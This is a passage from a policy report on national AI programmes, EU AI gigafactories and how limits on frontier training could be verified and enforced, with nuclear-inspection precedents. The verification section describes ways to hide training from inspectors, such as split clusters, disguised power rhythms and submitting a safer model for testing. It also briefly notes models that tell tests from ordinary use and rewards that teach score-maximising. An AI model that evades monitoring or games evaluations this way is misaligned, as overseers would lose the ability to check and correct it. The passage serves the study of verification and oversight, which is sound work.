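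Perhaps for that reason, more countries are training models from scratch. Such models make up about 40% of the projects in the August data, and all of them are far behind the frontier. Most have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

South Korea has one of the most ambitious efforts to build AI at home. A group led by SK Telecom, the carrier that later lost access to Mythos, trained a model with 519 billion weights on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips over about 73 days. A 100,000-chip cluster could do the same computing in about a day.

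### Four programmes compared

The Emirates, France, India and Britain have each chosen a different part of AI to control.

| Programme | What the country controls | What it still imports |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati Falcon models | Weights, funding and data-centre sites | American chips, under American conditions, and some cloud services |
| France's Mistral | A developer under French law, with its weights and staff | American chips and part of its investment capital |
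| India's Sarvam | Models for Indian languages, training data, rules on where data stays | All the chips in the national programme, much of its cloud computing |
| British programme | Public research computers, a testing institute, funding for British firms | Chips and nearly all its frontier models |

The Emirates have the most money. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) cites reports of $148 billion in AI investment at home and abroad since the start of 2024. Falcon, developed by a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, has open weights, so it is safe from a foreign cut-off. The government's cloud is more exposed to one, since CNAS lists it as a $3.54 billion deployment of more than 4,000 Nvidia chips on a service run by Oracle, an American company. K2 Think, another Emirati model, is adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, so the country also depends on Chinese developers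 for some of its models.

Mistral is a private company, but France has legal authority over it. Governments elsewhere also value it as a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese. Danish, Bulgarian and Polish projects have built on its models, and Morocco is working with it on Arabic and Amazigh. But Chavez found no new national model based on Mistral between February and the end of 2025, as European projects increasingly trained their own.

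India has concentrated on people the leading models serve badly. Sarvam covers all 22 of India's official national languages in text and speech, and rural patients use it to consult doctors over WhatsApp. American firms supplied all 38,000 chips in the national computing programme. Under an agreement signed in February 2026, the Emirati firm G42 will help build a large supercomputer in India with American hardware. The machine will operate under Indian law and keep its data in the country. Joshi calls arrangements like this "managed interdependence" and thinks they are the most that middle powers can realistically achieve.

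Britain has spread its effort more widely. CNAS names it among the few places with working programmes in computing, models and data, and Sovereign Fields (2026), a tracker of such projects, records a £500 million government fund launched in March. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is in London, but its owner is American, so the US government has more power over it than the British government does.

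All four programmes depend on American chips. CNAS points out that national data centres therefore move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another, but the layers differ in how fast a cut-off would hurt. Customers lost Fable 5 in an evening, whereas chips already in a data centre keep working after the seller stops shipping new ones. A country that owns both the machines and a copy of the weights would have a few years to find another source of chips, but not if an American company ran the machines.

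### Sharing the cost

ECFR proposes that the EU start a "capability club" with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would fund joint research on new approaches to AI, including systems that can act in the physical world, in the hope of finding a cheaper path than the American one. They would also share computing power, with the EU opening its largest sites to partners for a fee and getting time on British and Canadian machines in return. Poorer countries could then buy from the club instead of having to choose between American and Chinese systems.

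Research into a new approach could save a great deal of money if it succeeded, but ECFR accepts that turning it into a product would probably still take large amounts of computing. The Americans and Chinese could also adopt a published discovery, and they would have far more chips.

In Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, the investor Anirudh Suri suggests a smaller group in which India would contribute engineers, France low-carbon electricity and Japan precision hardware. Its members would share a "common compute reserve" for their researchers and start-ups. He cites Airbus and CERN as European precedents.

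Airbus began around 1970, when European manufacturers that were too small to match Boeing divided the work on one aircraft. French, German and British factories built different sections, and governments lent money for development. The British government had withdrawn in 1969, but the British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed and made the wings. The first Airbus flew with American engines, so the partners did not wait until they could make everything themselves. Airbus did not deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing until 2003.

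An AI developer cannot spread its costs over decades of sales, as Airbus did with its first model, because a frontier model is out of date within months. The work is also harder to split. One country can make an aircraft's wings and another its cockpit, but a large training run works best on a single cluster under a single team, so most members would be paying for a site in another country.

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve countries founded in the 1950s, is a good model for sharing the cost of a joint AI project. Its members pay according to their national income and share machines that none could afford alone. However, its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Governments want sovereign AI partly for defence, and publishing the weights of a powerful model would give criminals and rivals access to it. AI chips also lose much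 of their value in a few years, whereas the Large Hadron Collider has been useful to physicists since 2008.

Suri also warns that members may be tempted to leave the group for a separate deal with a superpower, as governments did over tariffs. He proposes setting up shared projects quickly, so that members would lose something by leaving. Quick results will be difficult because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

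### The European gigafactories

The largest pooled project under way is the EU's plan for AI gigafactories, which are data centres big enough to train advanced models. The EU originally planned four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. In July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partners, opened a competition to build up to seven.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each site to have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the strongest of Europe's existing public AI centres. If the benchmark is JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 chips, the minimum would be roughly 70,000 to 100,000.

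The EU's plan for AI gigafactories relies mostly on private money. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the EU would give up to €500 million to each of four smaller sites and up to €1 billion to each of three larger ones. National governments would match that, bringing public funding to up to €10 billion, and the European Commission hopes that private investors will add at least €20 billion.

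Only €1 billion of the EU's contribution to the AI gigafactories is firm, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique by the European think tank Open Future. The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028. The EU will also pay by buying computing time, worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, once a site is running. Companies therefore have to finance construction themselves and then find other customers.

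The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the plan and asks officials to give weight to European control when choosing the winning bids. Larger firms are more cautious. Deutsche Telekom, for example, is considering a bid but doubts that it makes economic sense, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

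The same article describes a bid to link sites in Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia, which shows how small states could host part of a project too big for any one of them. Firms from outside the EU may also join if their government signs a cooperation agreement, so the rules already allow something like ECFR's club.

Officials extended the deadline for the smaller sites to February 2027, and El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that bids for the larger ones are now due on 30 December. The Commission still expects to choose winners early in 2027. The winners would then have 18 months to start operating, so the first sites would open in the second half of 2028.

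By then Europe will be further behind American companies than it is now. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 550,000 current chips. A European site with 100,000 of the same kind would have the capacity of about 270,000 H100s, less than a fifth of Colossus 2's. Meta expects to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at one site by January 2028. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* compares the whole programme with the more than $600 billion that big American technology companies plan to spend on data centres in 2026 alone.

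Even so, a gigafactory could train a serious model. At full speed, 270,000 H100s would pass California's computing threshold for a frontier model in under five days. But the EU intends the sites to serve start-ups, researchers, public bodies and industry at once, and a competitive training run would need most of a site for weeks. In February the Commission launched a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Governments that want a European rival to Claude or ChatGPT would have to give one team priority over other users, most of whom would be voters and companies in other member states.

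### Why European firms still buy American

The gigafactories will also need customers. Open Future points out that the rules let large foreign cloud companies become the first big buyers of computing time, and that the services they sell on may fall outside the sites' conditions on European control. The EU could therefore help pay for data centres that Amazon, Microsoft and Google then fill. Officials allow foreign buyers because European demand may be too low at first.

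Most European companies choose an AI supplier on performance and value for money, according to experts interviewed for Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. American providers offer stronger models, greater scale and products that are easier to set up. The software company SAP wrote in June that "fully localized infrastructure may be neither feasible nor desirable", and that firms should concentrate on adopting AI quickly. Even companies close to governments work with American partners. In May, the French defence group Thales agreed to build a "sovereign" cloud in Germany with Google.

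Firms in finance and energy worry more about relying on foreign AI providers, because their regulators dislike dependence on a few suppliers from one country. Companies with valuable trade secrets also worry more, which Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe thinks helps explain why ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, bought a stake in Mistral.

Many large manufacturers spread their risk across several AI providers while still using the best models. Siemens uses American and European models alongside China's DeepSeek and Qwen, and Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. This costs them much less than backing a European champion. If every firm did the same, European developers would get some orders, but perhaps not enough to catch up with the leading developers.

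According to Meyers, supporters defend "buy European" rules by arguing that companies would accept worse or more expensive products for a time, and their orders would help European suppliers grow until they could compete. This argument is plausible for cloud services, which change slowly, but weaker for frontier models, because the suppliers' rivals are also growing and their budgets rise several-fold each year.

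The EU has not proposed such a rule for private companies. Its planned Cloud and AI Development Act would directly affect only public purchasing, and even there foreign suppliers could qualify in almost all cases by showing that they protect European interests. Airbus could count on early orders from Air France and Lufthansa, which were then largely state-owned, but European governments cannot tell Siemens or Renault which AI to buy.

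## Whether limits on AI can be checked and enforced

The four views first disagree about verification, which means checking that a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. Supporters of a treaty or a coalition need verification because a country that keeps to a limit while its rival secretly breaks it may end up worse off than it would be without an agreement. A country that only wants its own AI supply does not need to know what laboratories in San Francisco or Hangzhou are doing.

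### Finding the chips

Checks on AI limits could start with chips, because a frontier developer needs thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that governments could already track new chips. Inspectors would follow each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production at the handful of plants involved. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips with today's technology. The plan is weakest in China, because Huawei uses a separate supply chain that inspectors could follow only with Beijing's consent.

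Chips that companies already own are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain untraced. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI's public catalogue of the largest data centres covers only about 15% of the chips.

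Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers that normally serve much bigger buildings. In one test, a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket. Electricity records can help, because data centres draw power steadily day and night, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too. The records are also available only if the local utility hands them over.

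### How large a training run can hide

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips if each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run uses 40% of that capacity. Together the chips would do 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run would take 2.5 million seconds. The table repeats the calculation for smaller sites and for 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the MIRI treaty.

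| Chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW or more | 29 days | 7 hours | A very large industrial site |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 9½ months | 3 days | Cooling towers beside an oddly small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Cooling units like a hospital's |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 79 years | 9½ months | A 12-metre container |

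A developer would struggle to hide the first of these sites for a month. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, and with 10,000 it would finish the run in less than a year.

A developer could also train one model across several smaller sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, matching the cluster in the example, and each would draw only about 5 megawatts. Linking distant sites slows training, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers are having growing success with it.

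The MIRI ceiling is much harder to police than California's threshold. A developer could reach it in a month with a thousand chips, which satellites would probably miss. A company with 100,000 chips could reach it in an afternoon, so inspections every few weeks would be too infrequent to stop it.

Developers may not need 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer to train, many of them far fewer. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability every year, so a run small enough to hide becomes more useful to a developer who cheats.

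### Checking what a known data centre does

A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a register of every computing job. If inspectors could confirm enough of the entries, they could show that the chips had too little time left for a forbidden training run. They would have reason to look more closely at implausible entries, such as a billion dollars of computing that a major AI company had listed as weather simulation.

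The entries are hard to confirm. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs and compare the results, but the jobs contain a company's most valuable secrets. The inspectors would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to arrange.

Power meters might reveal less but could still help detect large training runs. In such a run, thousands of chips compute and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly, which doesn't happen when the chips are answering customers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply, outside the operator's control. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of it in five-minute windows, with a 1% false alarm rate.

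They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only one, which varied the amount of work in each step enormously, hid the training from the meter. It did so in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93–267% more computing to get the same result. These figures are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data centre, and other equipment with a regular cycle would trigger false alarms.

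A similar method compares the electric current flowing to the chips with recordings of the jobs the operator has declared. In the tests reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), it worked as long as the recordings covered every declared job. When one was missing, the monitor sometimes raised alarms about honest work, and sometimes became too tolerant to detect cheating, with no outward sign of a problem. An alarm also shows only that a job does not match the declarations, which may have an innocent explanation.

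### What is ready now

Governments could start the low-technology checks immediately. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody moves the chips. Investigators can interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the other methods they reviewed need years of research.

A limit on data links might be an exception. Inspectors would let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The chips could still answer questions in text, but the slow links would severely hamper a large training run. The limit would require only small changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code, though inspectors would have to watch the cables.

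Methods built into the chips are further off. A chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it replies to servers around the world, but a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies. Engineers could also add a tamper-proof processor that records what each chip does. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought one version might take less than two years to design and test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model as needing research, and found no prototype of a system in which several governments would have to approve a run before it could start. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a device that would record all the data entering and leaving a cluster.

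Scher and colleagues nevertheless believe their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it today, because inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, they have a crude but reliable fallback, which is to have the operator switch the chips off and check that they stay off. This makes the treaty easier to verify than a milder agreement that lets companies keep training under supervision. However, the treaty would cost companies a great deal, and few governments would accept it unless they were badly frightened.

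### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Algorithms are harder to monitor than chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method with a few small experiments. The MIRI treaty would therefore have governments interview researchers. Its drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough to interview. The treaty would also place auditors inside some organisations and offer asylum to people who exposed a violation.

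METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, recently spent several months examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which gives some idea of what outsiders can learn about an AI company. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. The increase was clear only when METR counted models that Anthropic had not released, so a government that tested only products on sale would have missed it.

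Anthropic also redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of what might slow the trend down and some of the findings behind METR's conclusions about risk. A company that invites inspectors can reasonably protect its secrets, but a rival government would suspect that the redactions hid a violation.

A developer could evade tests of finished models by submitting a safer model than the one it uses. Secure areas on the newest chips might let inspectors confirm, without seeing the weights, that the tested model is the one in use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even a test of the right model could mislead, because some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

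### What a capability threshold would measure

An agreement needs a measure that determines when its duties apply. Training compute is relatively easy to count but a poor guide to ability, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity instead, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a piece of text) in material it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports log-perplexity, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions.

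GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a prediction loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the most recent of the three. Pachocki expects more abilities that nobody can predict to appear at a loss of around 0.68–0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they have a new way to monitor their models' behaviour.

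OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy eight days later. They argued that people could lose control of a system they could not understand, even if it followed human intentions perfectly. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. The proposal did not explain who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot check the published scores either, because OpenAI measured them on its own private code.

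Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses, including that developers use different test texts, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that perplexity does not reflect gains from teaching a model to reason step by step. Kaplan focused on the second weakness in Anthropic's reply on 4 December. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical perplexity, at 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many ability tests. GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

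Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure and would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Flawed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. He would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based in the company. He would also make developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

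Kaplan's examples are convincing against using perplexity as the only limit, but it is still useful. A METR employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers it to compute because much of the recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. An international body could test each company's base model on the same secret text, which would make the scores comparable and harder to game. A rough measure would be good enough for calling a meeting of governments, as the Call for Control proposes, but a ban would need one that a company's lawyers could not easily dispute.

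### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of checking limits on a dangerous technology. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors measure it, seal it and monitor it with cameras.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had done so several times. When they asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN Security Council, with China abstaining, only asked it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal but left in 2003. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

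Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After the war, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at the same site. Their rules had directed them to declared material. An AI inspector might similarly examine every listed data centre and miss the unlisted ones. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country can choose whether to accept it.

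Iran also concealed nuclear work for years before an exiled opposition group exposed its enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. In a 2015 deal, it accepted much closer monitoring, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the deal's limits. The United States left the deal in 2018 anyway, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites soon afterwards. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

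Nuclear inspectors' findings mattered most when a great power wanted to act on them. In 2011 the IAEA reported Syria to the Security Council over a building, very likely a secret reactor, that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China opposed any action, and the Council took none.

Nuclear inspections are also a discouraging precedent for AI. Inspectors can find traces of uranium and plutonium on a wall years later, but a developer can delete the records of a training run. And the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose, whereas an AI agreement would have to begin with the strongest countries.

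One precedent for checking limits on AI chips is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range missiles. For thirteen years, American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and their counterparts in Utah. Counting missiles at a factory gate is much like counting chips, and the two rivals accepted it while they still distrusted each other. But both leaders wanted the treaty, and the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

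### A country that stays outside

An agreement would also have to deal with countries that never join or that leave. MIRI suggests that members forbid their citizens and companies from funding or equipping banned research anywhere, or teaching others to do it. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that could not buy new ones would gradually lose the ability to train strong models. A member that left would have twelve months to help neutralise its large clusters. If sanctions failed, members could use cyberattacks and then seize or disable the hardware.

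MIRI cites the severe sanctions on North Korea and other countries' repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, but these examples are not very reassuring. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and sabotage delayed Iran without settling the dispute. Four countries outside the original five now have nuclear weapons. The world has survived that, but MIRI believes that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity, so by its own reasoning an AI agreement would have to work much better.

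Limits on AI are easier to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons in one respect, because no newcomer can make a frontier chip, whereas North Korea could produce plutonium in its own reactor. Export controls could therefore hold back most outsiders for years if the United States and China both enforced them. If either country stayed outside an agreement, its members would have little left except economic pressure or force, since China has its own chip industry and the United States has its own chip designers and cloud providers.

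### What a coalition could check without the two producer states

Middle powers could thoroughly verify each other's compliance with AI limits by opening their data centres to inspectors. This would be relatively easy, since few of them have anything to hide.

The coalition could also learn much about the United States and China from outside. Satellites would show new data centres being built, and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could compare their chip companies' records to estimate how many American-designed chips went where. But American and Chinese companies do not hide that they are training frontier models, so the coalition would need to know what those models can do and whether they are under control. It could not install power meters in American data centres or question Chinese researchers without permission. If the United States promised to stop training, satellites could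 not confirm it, because the same data centres would keep running to serve customers.

Experiments could help resolve some of this disagreement. A member government could hide clusters of different sizes among its data centres and let other members search for them. If they reliably found the 10,000-chip sites, supporters of a treaty would have much better evidence than they have today. If they missed 50,000-chip sites, a limit on training would depend mostly on trust. Kimpson and colleagues' results come from simulations, so engineers could also put power meters on a large working data centre and pay its operators to try to evade them.

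An audit of the chip supply would test the most important number, the million or so chips that are unaccounted for. If investigators could trace all but a few thousand, nobody could have a secret cluster big enough for a frontier training run. If several hundred thousand remained untraced, inspectors could never be confident that they had seen everything. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could begin the audit themselves, but American companies such as Nvidia hold many of the sales records needed to finish it.

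## How much bargaining power smaller countries have

Inspectors could check some limits on AI, but only if the American and Chinese governments let them in. To get that access, or even just a reliable supply of American models, other countries would need something to offer or withhold. An asset gives a country bargaining power when the other side needs it, cannot soon replace it, and believes the country would withhold it.

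### What each country holds

Dada, who wants Europe to negotiate for access, lists most of these assets. The replacement times in the table are rough estimates.

| Asset | Main holders outside the United States and China | How soon the United States could replace it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chip features | Netherlands | A decade or so | Withheld from China since 2019, under American pressure |
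| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Partly at once, fully in several years | Never withheld from the United States |
| Other chipmaking equipment and materials | Japan | A few years for most items | Restricted to South Korea in 2019 and to China since 2023 |
| Energy and sites | Canada, France, Norway, the Gulf states | About two years, the time it takes to build elsewhere | The Emirates traded sites for chips |
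| Talent | Britain, Switzerland, Singapore | Months, since people can move | No smaller country has withheld it |
| Customers | The EU, India, Japan | Not replaceable, but companies can do without some of them | The EU's AI Act |

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are the strongest asset on the list. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin mass production with EUV until 2019. A competitor could go faster now that the design is proven, but probably not by much.

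The Dutch government would find it hard to use ASML's EUV chipmaking machines as leverage against the United States. ASML's biggest customers are in Taiwan and South Korea, so an embargo would hurt other middle powers first. ASML also depends on American suppliers. The light source in every EUV machine comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, and the US government could stop those shipments.

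SK hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory in AI chips, but their American rival, Micron, could expand. The two South Korean companies also run large factories in China that need American permission to bring in new equipment. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of this memory to China, including memory made in South Korea. When the June order cut both companies off from Mythos, they kept supplying memory to American chip designers.

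Japan's Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the machines that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, but American companies sell competing machines for many other steps in chipmaking.

In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tried using this kind of power against South Korea by tightening exports of three materials that chipmakers need. Production in South Korea did not stop. Companies there found other suppliers and made more of the materials at home, and by the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, they depended on it less.

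A country that offers energy and sites to an AI company gains power over the company only after it has built there, because until then the company can choose among many countries. The country therefore has to settle the terms of access while its position is weak, and can enforce them only later.

A government cannot withhold AI researchers from other countries if they are free to emigrate. The United States came close to withholding talent in October 2022, when it barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and many American engineers there stopped work. Those engineers could return to the chip industry at home. If Britain gave Google DeepMind's researchers a similar order, many of them could move to California.

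Dada warns that any single asset is fragile because technical progress can make it redundant. She proposes joint bargaining, which depends on whether governments would use their assets. The record on chip equipment gives some indication of whether they would.

### Who moved whom on chip equipment

China was close to getting its first EUV machine in 2019, but the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, stepped in late to stop ASML from selling it, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which the Dutch still allowed. They used these to make advanced chips, including Huawei's AI chips, by exposing each wafer several times. This process costs more and yields fewer working chips.

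The United States restricted its exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Both agreed early in 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September.

The Dutch rules left out two of ASML's older chipmaking machines, the 1970i and 1980i. That October the United States restricted them on the grounds that they contained some American parts. According to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian account of Reuters reporting, Dutch members of parliament then asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML had trouble getting licences from two governments at once. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models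 and copied the American wording into its own rules.

In each round, the United States decided on a restriction and the Netherlands adopted it later. Japan also followed the American lead. Pressure may not fully explain this, since the Dutch trade minister at the time, Reinette Klever, said she had acted for her own country's security. The Netherlands and Japan also benefited when the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, because it exempted countries that had controls of their own.

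The Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. It argues that the Netherlands takes part in every major negotiation on export controls because only ASML can make EUV machines, and that South Korea should make itself just as indispensable. So far, taking part has given the Dutch more influence over how the controls work than over whether they exist.

The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both American parties introduced in April 2026, would further test the bargaining power of countries that make chipmaking equipment. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and others 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign-made machines containing American technology. The bill would also end the servicing of machines already in China.

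A threat to stop servicing chipmaking machines may matter more than a ban on selling them. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance their output of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. A supplier of complicated machines therefore keeps some power over its customers after the sale. Critics of the MATCH Act say Chinese engineers might learn to maintain and copy the machines.

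The Dutch government has resisted this time. In June its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, made what he called an exceptional trip to Washington to lobby Congress against curbs on ASML's sales. He told Bloomberg that the Netherlands wanted to keep sensitive technology out of dangerous hands but that this had to be voluntary (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). In November the government formally rejected the bill. China provided a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and ASML's finance chief expects that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14–15%.

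But the Dutch have not threatened to withhold anything from the United States in return. IO+ reports that some Dutch critics accuse the government of letting Washington push it around even though ASML is Europe's strongest source of leverage. They also point out that Nvidia may sell advanced chips to China if it gives the US government a quarter of the proceeds.

China can retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China, and European carmakers began to run short. The Dutch government suspended its order seven weeks after issuing it. IO+ also describes new Chinese decrees under which Beijing could heavily punish a foreign firm for dropping a contract because of another country's sanctions. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML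 may have to break either American or Chinese law.

### What the European market has won

Customers are the only asset on the list that nobody can copy or move elsewhere. A large market can set conditions on companies that want its customers badly enough, and the EU has tested this on frontier developers with its AI Act.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

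A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and the Commission had said that companies outside the code would face stricter checks, according to *AI Act* by the French law firm UGGC Avocats.

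The signatures are only modest evidence of European influence. Most of these companies had already published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, so the code contained little that was wholly new to them. Changes that a company would not otherwise have made would be better evidence, but those are hard to see from outside.

**Delayed releases.** Companies sometimes threaten to keep products out of Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research group GovAI, measures how often they delay or withhold AI models there, based on 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% came later to the EU than to the United States or were withheld from the EU, compared with 7% for Britain. Meta delayed or withheld releases most often, including about 26% of its releases in the EU.

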